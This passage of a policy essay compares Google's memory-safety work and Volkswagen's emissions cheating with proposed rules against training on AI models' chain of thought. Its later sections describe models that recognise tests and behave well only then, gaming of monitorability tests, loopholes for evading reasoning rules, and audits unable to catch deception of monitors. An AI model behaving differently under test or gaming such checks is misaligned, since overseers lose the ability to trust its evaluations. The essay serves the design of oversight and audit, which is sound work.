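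Google acknowledged at the time that the fall might have other causes, since it had also improved its defences and its bug-finding tools. But it noted that other projects had used the same tools without seeing a similar change. Later evidence also suggests that Rust reduces memory vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release, compared with a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure depends on a single flaw in fairly young code. Still, even if researchers had missed 99 more, the Rust code would have 20 flaws per million lines, one-fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

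### What prevention cost Google

Google had C++ code it could not replace soon, so it turned on run-time checks in the standard library, a collection of ready-made lists and other structures that most C++ programs use. It did this in Chrome in 2022 and later across the servers that run Search, Gmail and YouTube. The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%, according to its paper *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024).

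At that rate, a company with a million fully used servers would need about 3,000 more, and Google described the added computation as a substantial commitment of computing resources. The engineers had to introduce the checks slowly, because programs that used to continue after a harmless error would now stop. They turned the checks on in tests first, where they found and fixed hundreds of bugs, then extended them to live services over several months. After a careful review, a few speed-critical pieces of code still run without the checks.

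In return, the checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, and Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers.

Rust turned out to save Android's engineers time. Vander Stoep found that they had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Part of the difference may be because C++ changes more often touch old, complicated code, and the comparison leaves out the cost of training staff. Even so, a company that believes these figures has a selfish reason to switch, even without assurance that its rivals will.

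### The Secure by Design pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a campaign called Secure by Design in April 2023 to get software makers to take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, CISA (2023) and its partner agencies asked each company to publish a plan for eliminating memory errors. CISA warned the industry not to put off the problem for another decade.

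In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's voluntary pledge, whose seven goals included wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and faster installation of security updates. Only one goal could lead a company to tackle memory errors: acting within a year to reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability. A company could choose a different class and keep writing new products in C++. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA had wanted firmer commitments but industry executives objected.

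The number of signatories grew to more than 250 by CISA's count, and to about 300 by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The number of signatures is little guide to what changed, as was true of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Signatories reported their own results, which CISA collected in its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* without endorsing them. After six months, signatories reported significant improvements (The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*), and CISA's Jack Cable said the pledge had "exceeded expectations" (The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Ellis was less impressed in *Secure by Design from Pledge to Practice*, because some signatories had disclosed so little.

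### What became of the roadmaps

CISA and the FBI made the request for roadmaps more specific in October 2024. The revised version of their *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) called it "dangerous" for makers of critical infrastructure software to have no published roadmap for products written in memory-unsafe languages, and gave them until the end of 2025 to publish one. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. The agencies acknowledged that migration takes a lot of time and money, and said their guidance was not binding.

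The campaign's three leaders left before the deadline. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations in April 2025 amid cuts to the agency. CISA's acting director said its approach would "evolve". In June, CISA (2025) and the National Security Agency still published another guide to adopting memory-safe languages. But companies that missed the deadline for publishing a roadmap faced no penalty.

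Three weeks after the deadline, the White House budget office withdrew a stronger measure, a 2022 policy requiring federal agencies to obtain statements from software suppliers that they followed certain secure development practices. The policy didn't require memory-safe languages, but it gave the government some influence over how suppliers wrote their software. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) made each agency head responsible for deciding what assurance to seek. The budget office called the old process "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). That description is open to doubt, because Lipner, the director of an industry group, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that its members had not found the statement especially burdensome.

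By autumn 2026 CISA was dealing with other problems. In September it ended its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities as AI tools produced a huge number of bug reports (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). In October it published a new strategic plan while still recovering from major staff cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Its announcement of the pledge is now archived on its website. The campaign's former leaders have continued outside government. Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit in November, and *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that the industry's incentives still reward speed over safety and that AI is now finding kinds of flaws that engineers have understood for decades.

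### Why Google moved

Government pressure can't explain the best results, because Android changed its approach in 2019 and Chrome turned on its checks in 2022, both before CISA's campaign began. The campaign may have helped security staff at other companies persuade their managers, but there is little public evidence of how often that happened.

The shrinking burden of memory safety matters more. Compilers became better at removing unnecessary checks, and Google's engineers removed one that the compiler had missed, which reduced the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. They contributed the fix to the shared library, so every other company using it got the fix too. Rust had also matured enough by then to replace C++ in parts of an operating system.

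The benefit was also easy to measure. If flaws turn up at random, a yearly total of 223 would normally vary by about 15, its square root. The fall to 85 was far too large to be luck, so within three years the Android team could show managers that something had changed.

It helped that Google controls so much of the software. Its decision reached billions of users, and Google itself saved money on emergency repairs. A small firm that sells a few thousand devices would pay about as much to retrain each programmer but get less in return.

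Even under these conditions, adoption is slow. Rebert's slides suggest the industry might complete the transition in 2060, or in 2035 if AI can translate old code, with a question mark after both dates.

### Where scheming is different

Google could measure the slowdown in advance by building the same program with and without the checks. A developer can do something similar for a low-overhead practice such as hiding the chain of thought from graders. To learn what it would lose by giving up recurrent depth, the developer would have to train two large models or extrapolate from small ones. Competitors would also value the result because it would reveal how much the design saves, whereas Google's published figure of 0.30% revealed no such secret.

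The benefit is much harder to measure than the cost. In the insurance example, a practice halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Over ten years, the developer would have a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the practice and a 99% chance with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the practice worked, even though the practice might be well worth its cost.

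Smaller failures are more common, but the number found depends on how hard people look. This is also true of software vulnerabilities, and Android's count rose slightly in 2023 partly because researchers submitted unusually many reports. But a memory error doesn't change when someone looks for it, and anyone with the right input can reproduce it. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, so a fall in detected scheming is much weaker evidence of improvement than a fall in memory vulnerabilities.

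Bounds checks slowed programs less as compilers improved, whereas keeping reasoning readable could put developers at a growing performance disadvantage if designs that reason without text keep getting better. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe also goes to people outside the company. Readable reasoning does help a developer's engineers notice when a model is exploiting a broken test, but nobody has shown that it saves a developer as much as Rust appears to have saved Google.

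### What developers could copy

Google's habit of measuring and publishing how much its safety measures slow down its software would transfer well to AI training. A developer could train small models with and without a practice and report the difference in computing power and test scores, as Tice and colleagues did for data filtering. But a published figure encourages imitation only if it is lower than people feared. Google called its slowdown "surprisingly low", whereas a developer that announced a 20% rise in computing costs would probably discourage its rivals from adopting the practice.

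Starting with new models should be easier than starting with new code, because frontier developers replace their models every few months. A rule that applied only to models whose training had not begun wouldn't force companies to discard finished work, and it could still cover most use within a year or two. But models don't become safer with age, and people can keep using copies of old open-weight ones. Behaviors can also pass from old models to new ones. OpenAI found that training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

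Developers could also copy the way Rust prevents mistakes. A C++ programmer has to remember to check that a position is within a list before using it, while Rust checks automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep reasoning text away from their graders, but both let some through by accident. A training system could prevent this by removing the reasoning before any grader receives the answer, and by blocking any run in which a grader has access to the reasoning. Developers could build these safeguards into each new training task without first repairing the old ones.

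Some methods, such as Bakker and Anwar's reward for informative reasoning, need an exception. Rust lets programmers write code that its guarantees don't cover, but they must label it "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is labeled this way, and reviewers give it extra attention. A similar label in a developer's training code would show an inspector where to look first.

One large firm could then show that the practice is feasible, as Google did for memory safety. That might be enough to spread automatic protection of the chain of thought, because the cost is low and other developers could copy the design. A successful model without recurrent depth would show only that a developer can manage without it, and competitors would still have to decide whether to give up the savings from recurrent depth.

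## Compliance on paper: Volkswagen's emissions software and training rules

Google had little to gain from faking its progress on memory safety, because fewer flaws saved it money. Carmakers have more to gain from faking clean diesel exhaust, because cleaning it makes a car more expensive or less convenient, and most of the benefit goes to people who breathe the air near the road. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limit in the laboratory but exceeded it by up to 40 times in normal driving, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

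### How the cars passed

The limit applied to nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. In 1998 the US government announced much stricter standards, which car makers had to meet in full by model year 2007. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engine supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that met the new limit and still attracted enough American buyers. In the larger cars, cleaning the exhaust properly would have used more AdBlue, the fluid at the centre of the 2021 cartel case, and would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent refills.

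In the official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence and increased the exhaust cleaning during the test, then reduced it on the road. When parts began to fail in 2012, the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They improved the software's test detection by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers a car on rollers. Volkswagen also installed this change in cars it had already sold, and told their owners that it was an improvement.

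American law already banned such software. A manufacturer had to list and justify every device that adjusted the emission controls according to speed, temperature or similar conditions. Volkswagen left its software off the list, and the EPA certified the cars based on the company's own test results, technical descriptions and signed statements. Better wording in the law would not have helped, because the EPA had no independent evidence that the statements were false.

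### How outsiders found out

That evidence came from a small project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed tests on rollers in California's laboratory. The worse of the two emitted half the permitted amount there, so it polluted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. The road tests also started with warm engines, which normally pollute less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen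 vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens. The third car, from another maker, met the limit on every type of route except hilly country roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

Three cars were too few to support general conclusions about diesels, but the results gave regulators a discrepancy to ask about. Volkswagen offered false explanations for more than a year before regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA made it public on 18 September.

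Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil payments of $1.5 billion, in addition to earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. A grand jury charged six executives and employees. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost at about $21 billion, or roughly $35,600 per car.

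If cheating was worth $1,000 a car (an invented figure), a company that expected this bill would have had a financial reason to cheat only if it thought the chance of discovery was below 3%. The supervisors probably did think discovery was unlikely. When engineers objected in November 2006, one supervisor approved the software and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

Other car makers may have made similar choices. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before Europe began road testing in 2017, and found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. Emissions past the ICCT's threshold indicate that a banned device is likely but don't prove it. If the finding is right, evading the rule had become closer to an industry norm than obeying it, and an honest manufacturer was paying for compliance while its rivals avoided the expense.

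### The same conditions in AI

Volkswagen faced a costly rule, a predictable test and a regulator that relied on the company's own evidence. An AI developer under a rule such as "do not train on the chain of thought" would face all three to some degree.

A developer currently loses little by not penalising a model's suspicious thoughts, although it gives up the early improvement that Baker and colleagues saw when they penalised them. Developers would be much more tempted to break a ban on recurrent depth.

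The closest equivalent to a roadside emissions measurement is a monitorability test. OpenAI has published most of the data for its own test, and a developer could train on similar tasks until the score looked good. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and one might learn to behave well only when it recognises one. This would work like the defeat device that Volkswagen's engineers programmed, but nobody would have designed it, so an investigator would find no incriminating email.

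Regulators also depend heavily on what developers report. The system cards that developers publish leave out most facts about training. The EU's AI Office can demand more information, but the first report it reads is one the developer wrote.

### Loopholes for a drafter to close

Volkswagen broke a clear rule. A rule about reasoning text is harder to write, so a company might avoid the cost without breaking it.

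Much would depend on how the rule defines "direct". Korbak and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning already shapes the chain of thought indirectly, because training favours whatever reasoning leads to a highly rewarded answer. A rule can't forbid that without forbidding reasoning models, so it has to separate direct pressure from indirect, and a company could define "direct" very narrowly. It might say that only a grader instructed to judge the reasoning applies direct pressure.

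This definition would miss filtering. Suppose a developer collects 100 transcripts from an older model, ten of which contain suspicious reasoning. A filter removes nine of the ten, and the developer trains a new model to imitate the remaining 91. Suspicious reasoning has fallen from 10% of the examples to about 1%, although no grader has rewarded or penalised anything. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists a similar case as an exception to the company's usual practice: filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the transcripts used to train Claude Mythos Preview. A drafter could include filtering by extending the definition to any process that has access to the reasoning and affects what the model learns, with named exceptions for methods such as Bakker and Anwar's.

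A rule might also cover only part of training. If it applied only to reinforcement learning on the new model, a developer could penalise suspicious thoughts in an older model and teach the new one to copy the older model's reasoning. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to evade a rule. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The rule would therefore have to require developers to record which models supplied training text and how they had trained those models.

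Pressure on final answers can also affect a model's reasoning. This is the hardest kind of pressure to deal with because developers can't stop grading answers, so a drafter couldn't ban the practice, but could require developers to test for its effect on reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that this kind of effect has made Anthropic's models noticeably less open in their reasoning than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering. He thinks it has mattered more than the accidental grading.

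Finally, a company could follow the rule throughout the main training run and then undo the benefit. It might teach the model to write tidier reasoning in a short final stage, or in an update after inspection, much as Volkswagen improved its software during routine maintenance. A developer that had filtered its pretraining data could put the removed material back later. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every version the company uses or sells and require it to repeat the tests after the last change.

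### Accident, bad faith and drift

None of the known cases of graded reasoning resembles Volkswagen's fraud. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to oversight in training because its priorities about avoiding this were unclear. The later cases were mistakes. The most recent figure comes from a report Anthropic published in August 2026, as cited in a news item on the trading platform Webull.

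| Model | Share of training episodes affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | A technical error, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | A separate error in computer use, office work and some science tasks, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | A grader received the reasoning, which OpenAI discovered by scanning past training runs |
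| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | Reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards |

The developers disclosed these errors themselves and had little to gain from them, so deliberate evasion is unlikely. The repetition is still hard to excuse, because the errors would have been easy to prevent. Redwood Research estimates that somebody could have noticed the larger Anthropic error in a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

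Repeated accidents can turn into something worse without anybody deciding to cheat. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to accept breaches of their own safety norms because nothing terrible has followed. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode its seals on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve. An AI developer that keeps finding graded reasoning and no visible damage could drift the same way. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that these show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

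A rule has to allow for honest mistakes without creating another loophole. If every leak brought a heavy fine, developers would have a reason not to look for leaks. But an allowance of, say, 1% of episodes would let a company expose all the training that mattered most, if that training made up less than 1% of the total. A better rule would require a prompt report of every leak, broken down by task type and training stage, and reserve heavy penalties for concealment. The best evidence of bad faith is what managers did once they knew about a problem. At Volkswagen, supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software, and staff later deleted files just before an order to preserve them took effect.

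### How much an auditor can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much people can rely on an audit's conclusions. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for the higher levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon after the paper appeared in January.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss | Cost and expected readiness |
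|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing, and the company's statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, with samples of training logs and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years of full access, with detailed logs and a full account of computing use | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
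| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

When the EPA certified Volkswagen's cars, its position was close to AAL-1. An audit at AAL-2 would probably have caught the leak that affected 8% of episodes, but Brundage and colleagues expect the lower two levels to be better at finding errors than fraud. Catching another fraud like Volkswagen's would take AAL-3. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. That seems adequate for cheap rules that companies break mainly by accident, but it would be too weak to enforce a ban on a design that saves $1.4 billion a year. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing, but even several million dollars a year is a tiny expense for a frontier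 developer. Secrecy and unfinished technology are harder problems than cost.

The natural place to start is with training logs that record exactly what each grader received. In its review of OpenAI's error, Redwood Research guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At about four bytes each, the text would take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The developer could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log as it was written, so that later changes could be detected. Logs and fingerprints wouldn't reveal a run the developer never logged, which is why AAL-3 includes an account of all the computing power used.

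Anthropic's new controls aim to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes. At a rate of 0.1%, an inspector would have to read about 3,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak, so having software scan them all would make more sense.

Resident evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, could see changes as they happen, but they may come to trust the people they work beside. Barkett and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. Volkswagen's plea agreement offers a better model. The Justice Department chose the company's outside monitor from candidates Volkswagen proposed, could reject them all, and barred Volkswagen from employing the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also propose that someone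 other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

Staff often know about a breach long before an auditor does. Volkswagen's engineers objected in 2006 and again when their colleagues added the steering check, and supervisors overruled them both times. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. Inspectors could also use the written objections to decide where to look. Employees need legal protection if they take an objection outside the company, and Brundage and colleagues add rewards for whistleblowers at AAL-4.

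Unannounced checks are one remedy for tests that companies can predict. A week after exposing Volkswagen, the EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, and the later settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to catch it. Inspectors of AI developers could arrive at short notice and look at what the graders in a live training run were receiving, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its ordinary work. The West Virginia researchers could test a Volkswagen without the company's help, but nobody outside an AI developer can see its training runs, so inspectors would need a legal right to make these checks.

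Penalties matter only if these checks create a real chance of discovery. Even then, the penalties in current law are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Volkswagen paid for every 28 cars involved.

### Exhaust has a unit

Nitrogen oxide emissions have a legal limit in grams per mile, and any well-equipped laboratory can measure them. Volkswagen could lie about why its cars exceeded the limit, but it could hardly deny that they did. Scheming has no agreed measure. Researchers count suspicious acts in staged situations, and the count depends on which situations they choose and whether the model detects that it is being tested. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. A developer could therefore dispute in good faith a test result that suggested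 scheming, and its critics could do the same with a reassuring result.

An inspector can therefore establish whether a grader saw the chain of thought, but not how much the practice reduces the model's likelihood of scheming. Car regulators could measure emissions directly without knowing how the engine worked, whereas in AI the practice is easier to verify than the outcome. A company could also follow the rule honestly without getting the full benefit, as OpenAI largely did with Astra.
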